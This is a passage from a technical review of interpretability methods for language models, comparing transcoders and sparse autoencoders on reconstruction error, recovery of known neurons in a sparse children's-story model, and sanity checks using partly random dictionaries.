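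which is exactly 0.4 when $s = 1$. After one layer, the difference in direction could therefore account for all of the error.

Over more layers, the direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes much of the error in size. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream, normalisation in the original model divides everything by twice as much before the next layer. The local replacement model keeps the old divisor, so the input to its next layer is twice as large as in the original model. This part of the error comes from how researchers build the local model, so a better training objective for the transcoders would not remove it.

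Response sizes were also less accurate with larger dictionaries, and the directions seemed to get slightly worse. This fits the apparent fall in Jacobian alignment that Lindsey and colleagues saw as single-layer transcoders grew.

The case studies in *Circuit Tracing* use an easier test. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a group of related features at once and checked whether other features moved in the expected direction. They also tried the change at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse, because a graph's predictions are much more detailed than these experiments can check.

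### Recovering neurons that researchers know

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which parts a faithful dictionary should contain. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model for which this is known, with five layers, on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active may contribute to the output for a given token. This makes the neurons much easier to interpret. A language model given their descriptions predicted when they would fire with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

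The output of such an MLP is a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of description that SAEs and transcoders are supposed to find. Korznikov and colleagues trained both on the third layer, with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, the same numbers as in the MLP. For each true neuron, they found the feature with the most similar direction, then averaged the cosine similarities.

| | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP's output |
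|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Match with the neurons' write directions | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Match with the neurons' read directions | 0.564 | not applicable |

For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in this model's 256-dimensional residual stream would have a cosine of about 0.24. Korznikov and colleagues found that the transcoder came closer to the true neurons than the SAE did at every sparsity level and with every sparsity method they tried, including some that differ from the model's own. They attribute this to the training target. An SAE can use any set of directions that add up to the right output, while a transcoder also has to predict that output from the MLP's input.

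The transcoder explains 99% of the variance, but its read directions are only moderately close to the neurons'. If a feature's cosines with a neuron's two directions equaled the averages, its cosine with the neuron's contribution to the Jacobian would be $0.709 \times 0.564 \approx 0.40$. These averages may overstate the match, because the best matches for a neuron's two directions can come from different features.

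The loss in this experiment did not favour a wrong mechanism, because a transcoder that copied the neurons would have had almost no error with the same number of active features. Training still ended at a different solution with a low error. With Olah's repeated input, by contrast, the sparsity penalty gave the wrong mechanism a lower loss. This experiment therefore suggests that correcting the objective may not be enough.

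Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar without any sparsity. They trained a gated MLP to imitate a Gemma 3 4B MLP with the same architecture and number of neurons. The copy had an FVU of 0.023, but only 73% of the original neurons had a close counterpart in it. With a quarter as many neurons, the FVU was still no higher than 0.152, but only 6.3% of the original neurons had a counterpart.

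#### When neurons are the wrong reference

The children's-story model also gives a reason for caution about using neurons as the standard in ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which has 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed many sparse ones, with about 150 accounting for 80% of its associations. One dense neuron combined unrelated sparse neurons for body parts, time expressions and two kinds of verb or word patterns.

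Suppose researchers had only the dense MLP and trained a transcoder that recovered the original sparse neurons. Almost none of its features would match a single dense neuron, so under Shabalin and Piotrowski's definition they would be features without a clear counterpart in the model. If ordinary language models compress a larger set of features in this way, a transcoder with a low share of neuron features has not necessarily failed. This problem affects the Jacobian test less, because features that combine several neurons can still score well on it. But the dense MLP's Jacobian would also contain the side effects of superposition that Olah warned about.

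### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, tests whether common scores can distinguish a learned dictionary from a partly random one. It begins with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions much more common than others, as in real models. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common, and a TopK SAE recovered 43%.

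When every direction was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them and the other three still recovered almost none. The artificial directions also appear independently of one another, unlike the neurons in the children's-story model, on which a TopK SAE did poorly. Success on the simplest artificial data is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on real activations.

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. One had its write directions frozen at their random starting values, another had its read directions frozen in the same way, and the third could change its write directions only within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. Most of the results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

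The third version came close to the ordinary SAE on nearly every measure. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its features were about as interpretable. On RAVEL, the test of targeted edits to facts about cities, it matched or slightly beat the ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

But this version is less random than it sounds. A write direction at the limit has the form

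$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

where $r$ is the random start and $v$ is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can choose $v$ freely, as well as all the read directions. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that leaves a lot of room to learn. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse. They explained only 58–60% of the variance, and with 160 active features or more, the one with frozen write directions scored 0.57–0.62 on RAVEL, compared with about 0.73 for the ordinary SAE.

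The experiment shows that many dictionaries with quite different directions can get almost the same scores, including on RAVEL, which involves interventions. It does not show that random directions are as good as learned ones. RAVEL tests only whether some combination of features can make a chosen edit, not whether the model itself uses those features, and a large enough dictionary can usually supply such a combination.

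Korznikov and colleagues did not run these checks on transcoders and do not claim that the gaps would be the same. There is some reason to expect a similar result for TopK transcoders, since so many of their features stay near their random initialization. A transcoder with frozen parts would be an easy control for any new objective. If it gained as much from the objective as a fully trained transcoder, the gain would be poor evidence that training had found more of the model's own parts.
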